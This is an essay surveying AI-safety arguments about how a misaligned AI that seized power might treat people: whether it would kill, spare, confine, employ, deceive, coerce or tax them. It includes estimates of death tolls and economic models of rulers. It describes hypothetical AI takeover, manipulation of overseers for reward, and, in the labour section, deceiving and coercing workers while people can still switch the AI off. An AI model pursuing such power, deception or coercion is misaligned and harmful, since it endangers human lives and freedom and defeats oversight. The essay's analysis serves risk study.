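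An AI with a short deadline may have little use for control over people. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and taking over the world would delay the milk. Bales contrasts a system that must say within a minute whether to make a particular trade with one that tries to make as much money as it can forever. A reader of Carlsmith's framework pointed out that short deadlines have drawbacks for users, because an assistant with five minutes to fetch coffee should notice if much better coffee will be ready a second after the deadline. Bales also mentions that many systems with small tasks could agree to seize control and use it for all their goals, if this were easy enough.

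**Curiosity.** An AI whose goal is to learn also has reason to survive and gain resources. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with Atari games in which avoiding death helped a program to satisfy its curiosity as well as to finish the game. The effect on people would depend on what the AI was curious about. An AI curious about prime numbers might have a use for people's computers or electricity, and one curious about disease might have a use for their bodies. If an AI was curious about people themselves, they would be part of its final goal until it had learned enough.

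**Obedience to rules.** An AI that refuses to lie or use force itself has a reason not to take control, even if control would be useful. But an AI that wants as few people as possible to lie might watch everyone's conversations to achieve that. The wording of a rule also matters, because a ban on killing may not prevent an AI from confining people or from building another AI without the ban. Carlsmith thinks even rough prohibitions could restrain an AI that had only a few ways to take over, because developers could train it to avoid them. Such prohibitions would be less reliable against an AI that could find many other ways.

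**Human approval.** Everitt and colleagues discuss Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI would manipulate its overseer to get a better reward. In their terms, the AI would have an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. An AI seeking approval could earn it by doing good work, but it could also deceive people or change what they approve of.

The effect on people depends on what counts as approval. If the AI wants only a high score in a computer that records people's ratings, it might take over the computer and then have no use for the people. If it wants to do what an imaginary ideal judge would approve of, it does not need real people's approval either, but it might still seek power if the judge would want it to bring about a particular outcome.

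An AI whose final goal is for living people to approve of it would still need people after machines could do all their work. It might control their news, schools and medicine as a means to that approval, but its control over people would not be purely instrumental, because their approval would be the goal itself. It would also have a lasting reason to prevent them from disapproving.

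## Whether people would be kept alive, and in what condition

An AI with no use for people might still let them live if doing so took almost none of its resources. Since 2023, researchers have argued about how much it would take and whether an AI would give up even that.

### A billionth of the resources

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would destroy all life on Earth. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, the Earth would freeze and people would die, even if the AI had no interest in their bodies. People might also build a second superintelligence that could rival the first, and Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this. He also expects it to stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner,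 much as people may stop keeping cows once they can make beef without them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a takeover might well kill billions, but that the chance was nearer 50 percent than 99. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources by killing people. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, because industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the climate. He thought keeping the Earth habitable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. If an AI expected to draw on the resources of space at a steady rate for ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it one part in 120 billion of the total.

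With so little at stake, even a faint preference for or against human survival could decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that people would spend far more than that on protecting nature or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too. He considers complete indifference a less likely cause of mass death than three others:

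- AI systems might fight each other, and a few days' head start could then be decisive.
- A weak AI might have to threaten or kill people in order to win.
- An AI might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that did not care about people at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people, but he doubted that living people would benefit. Humans who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. An AI might similarly "preserve" humanity by replacing it with an improved copy, which Soares would count as killing everyone.

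### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives estimates based on these considerations. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. These are one person's guesses, and he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

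His definition of death includes an AI turning people into very different people without their consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. He therefore counts some people as dead whom others would describe as controlled.

Greenblatt expects industrial growth to be the largest single danger. He agrees with Soares that this growth would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to keep people alive, but he thinks doing so would probably delay growth by less than a month. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, but he still estimates that it would take less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Storing and running people as computer programs might take about a trillionth.

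His main calculation has two steps. He sees an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The chance that the motive exists and is sufficient is therefore

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about 70 percent. He then raises this a little, because the AI might care a good deal more than slightly or might not want to grow fast. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity.

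A slight motive to spare people could fail if rival AIs were racing each other, or if the AI never got round to such a minor task. It could also fail if the AI was impatient. If sparing people delayed all its gains by a month, an AI that discounted future gains by 5 percent a year would lose about 0.4 percent of their value, which is four million times as much as a billionth. But Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover that took years, and would be more willing to make a deal with people.

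| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The last row applies only if industrial growth has not already killed everyone. An AI might kill people to make its victory more certain, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. But an AI might limit the killing to keep human allies while it still needs them.

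The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. Expected deaths are then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of humanity.

These estimates could easily have been different. In the discussion under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people. He later lowered this to about 20 percent, though no experiment or event had settled the question in between.

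### Would slight caring be enough?

One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent, including cases where its reason to care was compensation from others. The reader imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use for its own purposes. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. The reader thought such a preference only about 1 percent likely, because developers who could instil it correctly would probably also have prevented the takeover. The reader thought a distorted version was far more likely, such as an AI that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work all day. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 15 percent reduces the result of his main calculation from 68 percent to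 12 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that an AI with some humanlike values would not necessarily set aside a small part of the future for people. In their view, flourishing people would have to be part of the outcome it most preferred, and caring about people in the right way is "a narrow target".

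Even an AI that cared about people in the right way might not give up the resources needed to keep them alive. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Another critic compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If shelf space is limited, the shopper buys only peaches rather than giving 1 percent of the space to apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy, which an AI could fill with something it liked better than people.

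This is a good objection to the idea that even a faint preference for people would save them. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will devote a tiny share of its resources to something no matter how rich it becomes. He observed that hardly anyone would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, including people who mostly judge outcomes by adding up the good in them. But humans are the only evidence for this kind of caring, and an AI might not have inherited it.

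John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, argued in 2026 against the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects either few deaths or near-extinction, partly because people would fight back if they saw the oceans begin to boil. They might stop the AI early, but if they failed, it would have a reason to kill the survivors. Societies also tend to limit the damage from a disaster until hospitals, power grids or armies fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Levin compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill something like 35 or 50 percent.

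He also doubts that an AI would weigh galaxies against human lives so calmly, since present systems often defy people while in a confused or malicious state. He gives these odds, which include futures without a takeover:

- 63 percent that AI kills fewer than 1 percent of people
- 8 percent that it kills between 1 and 99 percent
- 29 percent that it kills everyone, or all but a tiny fraction whom it keeps as if in a zoo

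Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die.

Levin's point about resistance is convincing for an AI that kills people by accident while they still have weapons and factories. It applies less to an AI that has already disarmed them. The comparison with airliners is also limited, because nobody chooses how many passengers survive a crash, but an AI could choose to keep exactly ten thousand people alive. In the last category, Levin treats the survival of such a group as almost the same as extinction. The death tolls are similar, but the lives of the survivors and their descendants would depend on how the AI treated them in captivity.

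### Alive, but not because they are useful

Most of these arguments for survival have little to do with people's usefulness to the AI. In Greenblatt's account, people survive because the AI cares about them a little or because someone else compensates it for sparing them. The compensation might come from aliens, or from distant civilizations that the AI never meets but expects to act as it does. Greenblatt later guessed that compensation accounted for perhaps 60 percent of his confidence and the AI's own kindness for 40 percent. An AI with these motives would not need to put anyone to work or run experiments on them, so his 75 percent estimate for avoiding extinction is not an estimate of how likely instrumental control is.

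*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs will likely take over nearly everything but leave humanity enough resources for a good quality of life, because they will care at least slightly about people's welfare. People would have no say in the wider future, but they could run their own affairs.

An AI could also spare people for one reason and control them for another. It might keep them alive because it cares about them a little, but confine them because free people could build a rival. Only the confinement would be instrumental. Soares argued that watching people would be harder than killing them, but a commenter on his post replied that several superintelligent police officers for every person would not take many resources compared with feeding that person. If so, very close supervision would add little to the resources needed to keep people alive, and an AI that spared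 them would have little reason to trust them instead of supervising them.

The same participant complained that Soares had left out people's value for trade and science. This omission matters more if keeping people alive takes only a billionth of the AI's resources, because a very small benefit would then justify it. For example, if data from living people improved the AI's results by two parts in a billion, the AI would gain by keeping them alive. Even then, it might need only a few thousand of them.

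### Life under a kind master

People who survived a takeover might live comfortably, but by Pettit's definition even a kind AI would dominate them. Sparrow contrasts such an AI with a democratic government, which does not dominate its citizens if it has to take account of their interests as they see them. Citizens must be able to challenge the government's decisions and ultimately overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

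Sparrow thinks that even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm people, they would not be free unless it was also unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.

Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" for domination, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with an AI and to work at pleasing it, as cats and dogs please their owners. He also expects them to find it hard to make plans while wondering how the AI would react. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

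This shows that being treated kindly does not make people free, but not that life under a kind AI would be as bad as death. People without political freedom still fall in love, bring up children and enjoy their work, and many would choose such a life over extinction. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists that they should see the prospect as a threat.

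Bales mostly sets aside how bad disempowerment would be, but he does distinguish between things that people might lose. A basketball coach has a lot of power over the players, but does not dominate them if they agree to it and it helps them. Bales describes two views of what makes such power acceptable. The first requires the powerful party to use it for the benefit of the people subject to it, and the second requires only that those people benefit. In the managed towns of the first section, the AI treats people's illnesses because healthy people are more useful. The first view counts this as domination, but a defender of the second might say that the medical care alone is not.

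An AI that controlled people to keep itself safe could leave much of daily life unchanged. Bales suggests that it might only have to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. People might even keep most of the Earth while AI systems built a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. They would have little influence over the future as a whole, but could still run a flourishing society of their own.

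An AI that kept people for their work or their bodies would probably go further in controlling them. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that even farmers who know their cattle well do not let them choose their own mates, because breeding affects future profits. The AI would have a similar reason to decide who had children. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares their warning to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but leave them paralysed from the neck down.

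There is a little evidence about how people feel when they survive in bad conditions. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a study in which slum-dwellers were less satisfied with their lives than richer people, but more satisfied than one might expect. They took pleasure in their families, their faith and the prospect of a job. Other research the paper cites links life satisfaction to material prosperity, but everyday feelings more closely to autonomy, respect and having someone to rely on in an emergency. An AI could provide material prosperity and still leave people miserable. No study has tested these findings on people who knew that their situation would never change.

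### Suffering as a by-product and as a tool

Sotala and Gloor argue that some fates may be worse than death, for civilizations as well as for individuals. They define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. More than 100 billion people have already lived, so even an AI that made eight billion people wretched for a lifetime would not reach that scale. An AI could reach it by spreading suffering through space or by creating enormous numbers of artificial minds. One published estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds.

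Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) classifies s-risks as incidental, agential or natural. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes incidental s-risks as unintended results of pursuing some large goal, and agential ones as involving intentional harm. Natural s-risks happen without anyone's intervention.

Suffering under instrumental control would often be a by-product. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might build worker robots or programs that feel pain, if pain were the simplest way to guide their behaviour. It might have less reason to give them pleasure. One psychological theory holds that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that told its workers exactly what to do might not want them to develop this way. The result could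 be a huge workforce that often suffered and was rarely happy.

Nobody knows which programs can suffer, so the size of this risk is very uncertain. An AI's slight concern for humans, which saves people in Greenblatt's calculation, might not prevent the suffering of the artificial workers who replace them. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI that cared only about humans, or minds very like theirs, could be indifferent to the pain of everything else it made.

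An AI could also cause suffering on purpose but without malice. For example, it might threaten to torture hostages unless another AI gave way, and then carry out the threat. Greenblatt thinks such threats are unlikely but would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. This suffering would be agential, because the AI intends it, and instrumental, because the AI intends it as a means to another goal.

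Tomasik notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that an AI beyond human control would not necessarily value preventing the suffering of weaker creatures. He leaves open whether such an AI would cause more suffering than the alternatives. A future that humans control could also contain a great deal of suffering, as factory farms do now.

### Exchanging extinction for suffering

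Messages like Turchin's, which try to persuade a future AI that people are worth keeping alive, could therefore do harm if they worked. The AI might spare people and then treat them so badly that they would have been better off dead.

How serious this objection is depends on the odds of decent treatment and on how bad the alternative would be. Suppose a decent life counts as 1, no life as 0 and a miserable life as −*w*. If an AI that spares people gives them decent lives with probability *q*, persuading it is better than extinction only if

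*q* − *w*(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > *w* / (1 + *w*).

Suppose a decent life counts as 1, death counts as 0, and *q* is the chance that people kept alive would have decent lives rather than miserable ones. If a miserable life is as bad as a decent one is good, *q* has to be more than 50 percent for being kept alive to be better than death on average. If a miserable life is ten times as bad, *q* has to be more than about 91 percent. Many people would reject counting death as 0, since killing eight billion people who want to live is a terrible loss in itself. Counting each death as −0.5 lowers the second threshold to about 86 percent.

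Sotala and Gloor expect people with different values to disagree about such trade-offs. They recommend looking for measures that make extinction or astronomical suffering less likely without making the other more likely. By that standard, the reason a message gives the AI for keeping people alive matters as much as whether the message works. Telling the AI that people would make valuable hostages gives it a reason to threaten them, whereas telling it that other civilizations would reward it for treating people well at least makes the reward depend on how people live.

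## People as labour while machines still need them

An AI that didn't care about people would still have reason to keep them alive if it couldn't run its own power stations. This may be the strongest case for instrumental control, because it applies to almost any long-term goal and does not depend on kindness or on what aliens might think. It requires only that AI becomes much better at planning before robots become good at mining, building and repair. But the AI's need for people may be temporary, because people who keep its machines running can also stop them, so it would have reason to replace them as soon as it could.

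### When AI could do without people

In the post *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace power lines, buildings and chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations.

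Even an AI that knew how to maintain power stations might not have enough robots to take over the work if people were still doing it when everyone died. Cotra doubts that this gap between knowing how and having the robots would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work.

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control of it while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. Such systems would be in Bales's Goldilocks zone.

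Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She debated this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, written for Asterisk magazine in the first half of 2026. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

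Much of Lee's doubt comes from his reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

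Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, in which case better AI would quickly make them more useful. She also thinks superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that people have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a bird.

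### Cameras and earpieces

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand people do unskilled physical work for a population of AIs. They wear head-mounted cameras and the AI directs them through earpieces, so they do not need the training of a chip engineer. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. An AI could make all the high-level decisions for a society while people followed its instructions. He hoped people would not put up with it.

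Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people this would take. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly all the work and a few thousand people filling the gaps, as in highly automated factories where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He argues that an AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could instead use a thousand robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them. That works only if a fragile robot can do the job, and replacing robots often will not help if their hands are too clumsy to connect a cable.

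Lee's better argument is that the work is spread out. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. Suppose an AI's economy needs the physical work of a million full-time workers, and robots do 99 percent of it. Just 10,000 people could do the rest if they were always where they were needed. But if there are 200,000 sites and each needs one person on hand at all hours, which takes four people working in shifts, the AI needs 800,000 people.

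The AI could reduce the number of people it needs by closing sites, storing spare parts or flying technicians around. It could also stop making most of what people now buy, though it would have to keep its workers fed and healthy. Cotra guesses, and Lee agreed, that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, she says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could matter a great deal in a takeover.

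### Hands, repairs and know-how

Robots can dance, which is hard for most people, but they struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Lee notes that the human hand has a great many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots may lack the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn such skills. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

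Durability may be just as important. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. Companies also have cheaper options than humanoid robots, such as a simple machine bolted to the floor that can do 90 percent of a task if a person carries the parts to it. Lee therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time. But he concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

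Some of the knowledge an AI would need is not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers have practical knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on many of these tasks by the time an AI needs this knowledge, because chips are in such demand that automating the work would be profitable. An AI that learned quickly could work out the rest by trial and error. Workers wearing cameras would also be teaching the AI to do their jobs without them.

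Companies are now making humanoid robots much faster, though the counts conflict. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry group's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a figure of more than 22,000 for the same period. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a December estimate by Counterpoint Research of just over 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months.

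The Chinese industry group believes the robots have moved beyond small trials into routine use. But Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that most are still in laboratories and showrooms, even though shipments quadrupled this year. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. The rise in production supports Cotra's forecast, but a robot that can greet visitors may still be far from able to repair a transformer.

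### How long the need might last

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect human labour directed by AI to be the first stage of very rapid industrial growth. Manual workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would watch what they did and advise them from moment to moment. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Altogether, physical output might rise about tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar add that these gains might come with a loss of freedom.

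People can only work so efficiently, so demand for more labour would then push companies to build better robots. People would keep the tasks they were relatively best at until robots could do those too. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world's factories took six years, but Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots building other robots could double their number in about a year. They also expect the growth rate to double each time the number of robots has doubled one to five times, as robots become easier to make.

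Starting from 40,000 humanoid robots, ten doublings would produce about 41 million, roughly as many as the workers Lee thinks an AI would need.

| How quickly the number of robots doubles | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Every six years | 60 years |
| Every year | 10 years |
| In one year at first, then twice as fast after every three doublings | About 5.4 years |

The slow case is close to Lee's median, and the middle case is close to Cotra's. The faster cases assume that robots can already do most of the work of building robots, so any years needed to reach that point must be added to those timelines. If people must do the work in the meantime, an AI might depend on them for from a few years to most of a lifetime.

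### Wages, persuasion, deception and coercion

The simplest way for an AI to get this labour is to pay for it, and AI agents can already hire people through online platforms. The AI needs money that people will accept, and it must offer them something better than their alternatives. Suppose a robot that could do a technician's work would cost 60, and the technician could earn 20 elsewhere. Any wage between 20 and 60 benefits both sides. If many other technicians would take the job for 21, the AI need not pay much more than that, but if they all bargain together, they can ask for nearly 60. If the robot's cost falls to 25, the most they can ask for also falls to 25. If it falls below 20, the AI has no reason to hire them.

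The earpiece also weakens workers' bargaining position. If anyone with two hands can follow the AI's instructions, each worker is easy to replace and can demand less than a technician who knows something the AI does not.

Persuasion requires people to believe in the AI's cause, or at least to expect it to win and want to be on its side. How hard this is depends heavily on how many workers the AI needs. An AI that needed 10,000 helpers would have to persuade one person in 800,000, and it could probably find that many enthusiasts for almost any cause. If it needed 40 million, it would have to persuade one person in 200, including some at every remote mine and power station.

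An AI could deceive its workers about the purpose of a project by dividing the work so that each person sees only a harmless part. People who do not know what they are building cannot decide to refuse. But secrets are harder to keep in large groups. If each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of discovering the truth and telling everyone, a project with 1,000 workers has about a 90 percent chance of staying secret for a year. With 100,000 workers, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000.

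Coercion requires a way to watch people and a credible threat. The cameras that let an AI guide its workers would also help it catch anyone who disobeyed. Coercion would work best for simple tasks that the AI can check by looking. Forcing a chip engineer to do good work would be harder, because the engineer might be the only one who could tell a deliberate mistake from an accident. The AI would also need guards. If its robots were not good enough to repair a pump, they might not be good enough to police a town, and human guards could refuse orders too.

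An AI might combine these methods, paying most people well while lying about its plans and threatening the few who found out. Its strongest reason to deceive or coerce people would be to get them to build their own replacements. People who understood this could refuse and remain necessary for longer. But a strike can hurt both sides, and an AI with stored spare parts might outlast workers who relied on it for food. People therefore have the most bargaining power before a takeover, while they still control their own supplies and can switch the AI off. An AI that held power securely could let people run their own businesses and then tax their output.

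### Whether human help becomes a hindrance

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the opposite view. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, it argues that people would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power station or designing an experiment. As early signs of this, it claims that people paired with an AI play chess worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI often diagnose patients less well than the AI alone.

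Research on human and AI teams broadly supports the claim. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. On average, teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in experiments that also tested AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included that comparison, and the experiments varied widely.

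Whether people and AI do better together seems to depend heavily on which is better at the task alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations.

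*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the best-known medical example, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent on written cases, and those without it had 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Newer systems have helped doctors more. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 they had designed to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and discuss any differences. Among 70 clinicians, scores rose from 75 percent without AI to 82 or 85 percent with it, depending on who gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 87 percent (90 percent in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from the clinicians' scores with AI.

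Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. However, the physician, the AI or both were right in 94 percent of cases, so the physicians sometimes knew the answer when the AI was wrong. But they often couldn't tell when to trust themselves, and they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer from the AI.

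The supplement's claim about chess was not always true. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and computers beat the best computers in tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Chess programs have since become far stronger. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) explains that a person who overrules a much better player has many more chances to spoil a move than to improve it. People can still contribute by choosing and configuring the programs.

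People now seem to add very little to computers' play in correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move. Jon Edwards won the world championship that ended in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. According to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), only one of the other 120 games was an ordinary win, not counting games that one player seems to have forfeited. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, writes that until recently he could win by finding moves that the programs had missed. The many draws do not suggest, however, that people make the programs play worse.

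These studies are about people's judgement, whereas an AI that directed people through earpieces would make the decisions itself and use them for physical work. That split may suit both sides' abilities. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that the division of work may not be the cause. The evidence suggests that a very capable AI would soon have no use for people's advice. It does not show when the AI could do without their physical work, since even a slow electrician can be worth keeping if no robot can do the wiring.

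## People as taxed or enslaved producers: economic models up to 2026

An AI that needs human work could leave people to run their own farms, mines and workshops and take a share of what they make, rather than direct their work through cameras and earpieces. Economists have long studied rulers who live off such a share, and since 2018 a few have applied similar models to superintelligence, asking when a powerful and entirely selfish AI would benefit from restraint.

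### Bandits who settle down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) begins with a puzzle from China in the 1920s. Warlords held much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for fighting roving bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he stayed and kept taxing them while the bandits soon left.

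Olson argues that a bandit passing through has no reason to leave anything behind, so people who expect such visits produce little. But a bandit who settles down and keeps other bandits out can rob the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile. He will also forbid murder, because it reduces the number of people he can tax, and provide public services that increase what he can collect. Olson calls this stake in people's output an "encompassing interest", and compares the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

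The settled ruler still takes as much as he can. Suppose people's output falls steadily from 100 units with no tax to nothing with a tax of 100 percent. At a tax rate *t*, the ruler collects

100 × *t* × (1 − *t*),

which is highest at a rate of 50 percent. People then produce 50 units and keep 25, where untaxed they would have had 100. By Olson's reasoning, a ruler who gets half of any extra output will spend another unit on roads only if it raises output by at least two.

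Even this much restraint depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. If he cares only about the coming year, he goes back to acting like a roving bandit, because he gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would bring in that year.

### When nothing grows back

The first of the superintelligence models, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018), adapts an economic model called the jungle, in which the strong can take everything from the weak without losing anything and the weak cannot band together. An AI that is stronger than everyone and always has a use for more leaves people with nothing.

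Gans then drops some of the assumptions that make this so easy. An AI that makes paperclips may have no use for wood or cropland at first, but it can do research until it finds one. It may also start with no power, and then it has to rob the weakest people first and use the proceeds to become strong enough to rob the next. It becomes the most powerful if, at every stage, the additional resources it can take are worth more than those it must spend to take them.

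Olson's ruler limits what he takes from his subjects so that they keep producing things he can take later. Gans's jungle model has no production, only a fixed stock of things to own, so the AI loses nothing by ruining people.

Gans gives a different reason why an AI might restrain itself. If an AI can improve itself only by building specialised AIs, then to become powerful it must build one whose goal is power. That AI would be stronger than its maker, have a different goal, and want more resources than its maker has, so it would take its maker's resources too. An AI built to make paperclips would never switch it on if it foresaw this. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans concedes that this argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly or can be certain that its creations will obey it. He thinks the greater danger is a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

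### Punishment and flight

Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first published in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, returns to the idea of an AI that harvests what people produce. His AI wants the zinc they produce and gives their welfare no weight. The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that people worried about AI doom rarely offer serious models. In *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), on Marginal Revolution, he welcomed the paper as a contribution to a literature, though not the final word.

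Thompson begins with an AI that governments can still punish. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to impose a sanction, which hurts the AI but uses up some of their own resources. If they would lose 50 units from the theft and use up 30 on the sanction, they will impose it, and an AI that expects this buys the zinc. If the sanction would use up 80, they tolerate the theft. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would take too many resources. He thinks the same reasoning holds if the AI wants computer chips, political power or human labour.

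He then considers an AI that is too strong for any government but has equally strong rivals nearby. People cannot punish the AI, but they can move their production into a rival's territory. The AI may then "skim", taking little enough that people stay. The option to move protects people only if some rival would take less, perhaps because it has little use for zinc or is kinder. They also have to be able to leave, and a smelter can move at some expense but a zinc mine can't. Rival AIs might also agree not to compete.

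### Taxing people or seizing everything

If there is only one AI and people cannot flee, they have no options left. Thompson argues that they may still avoid the worst outcome, because the AI would be in the position of Olson's settled ruler.

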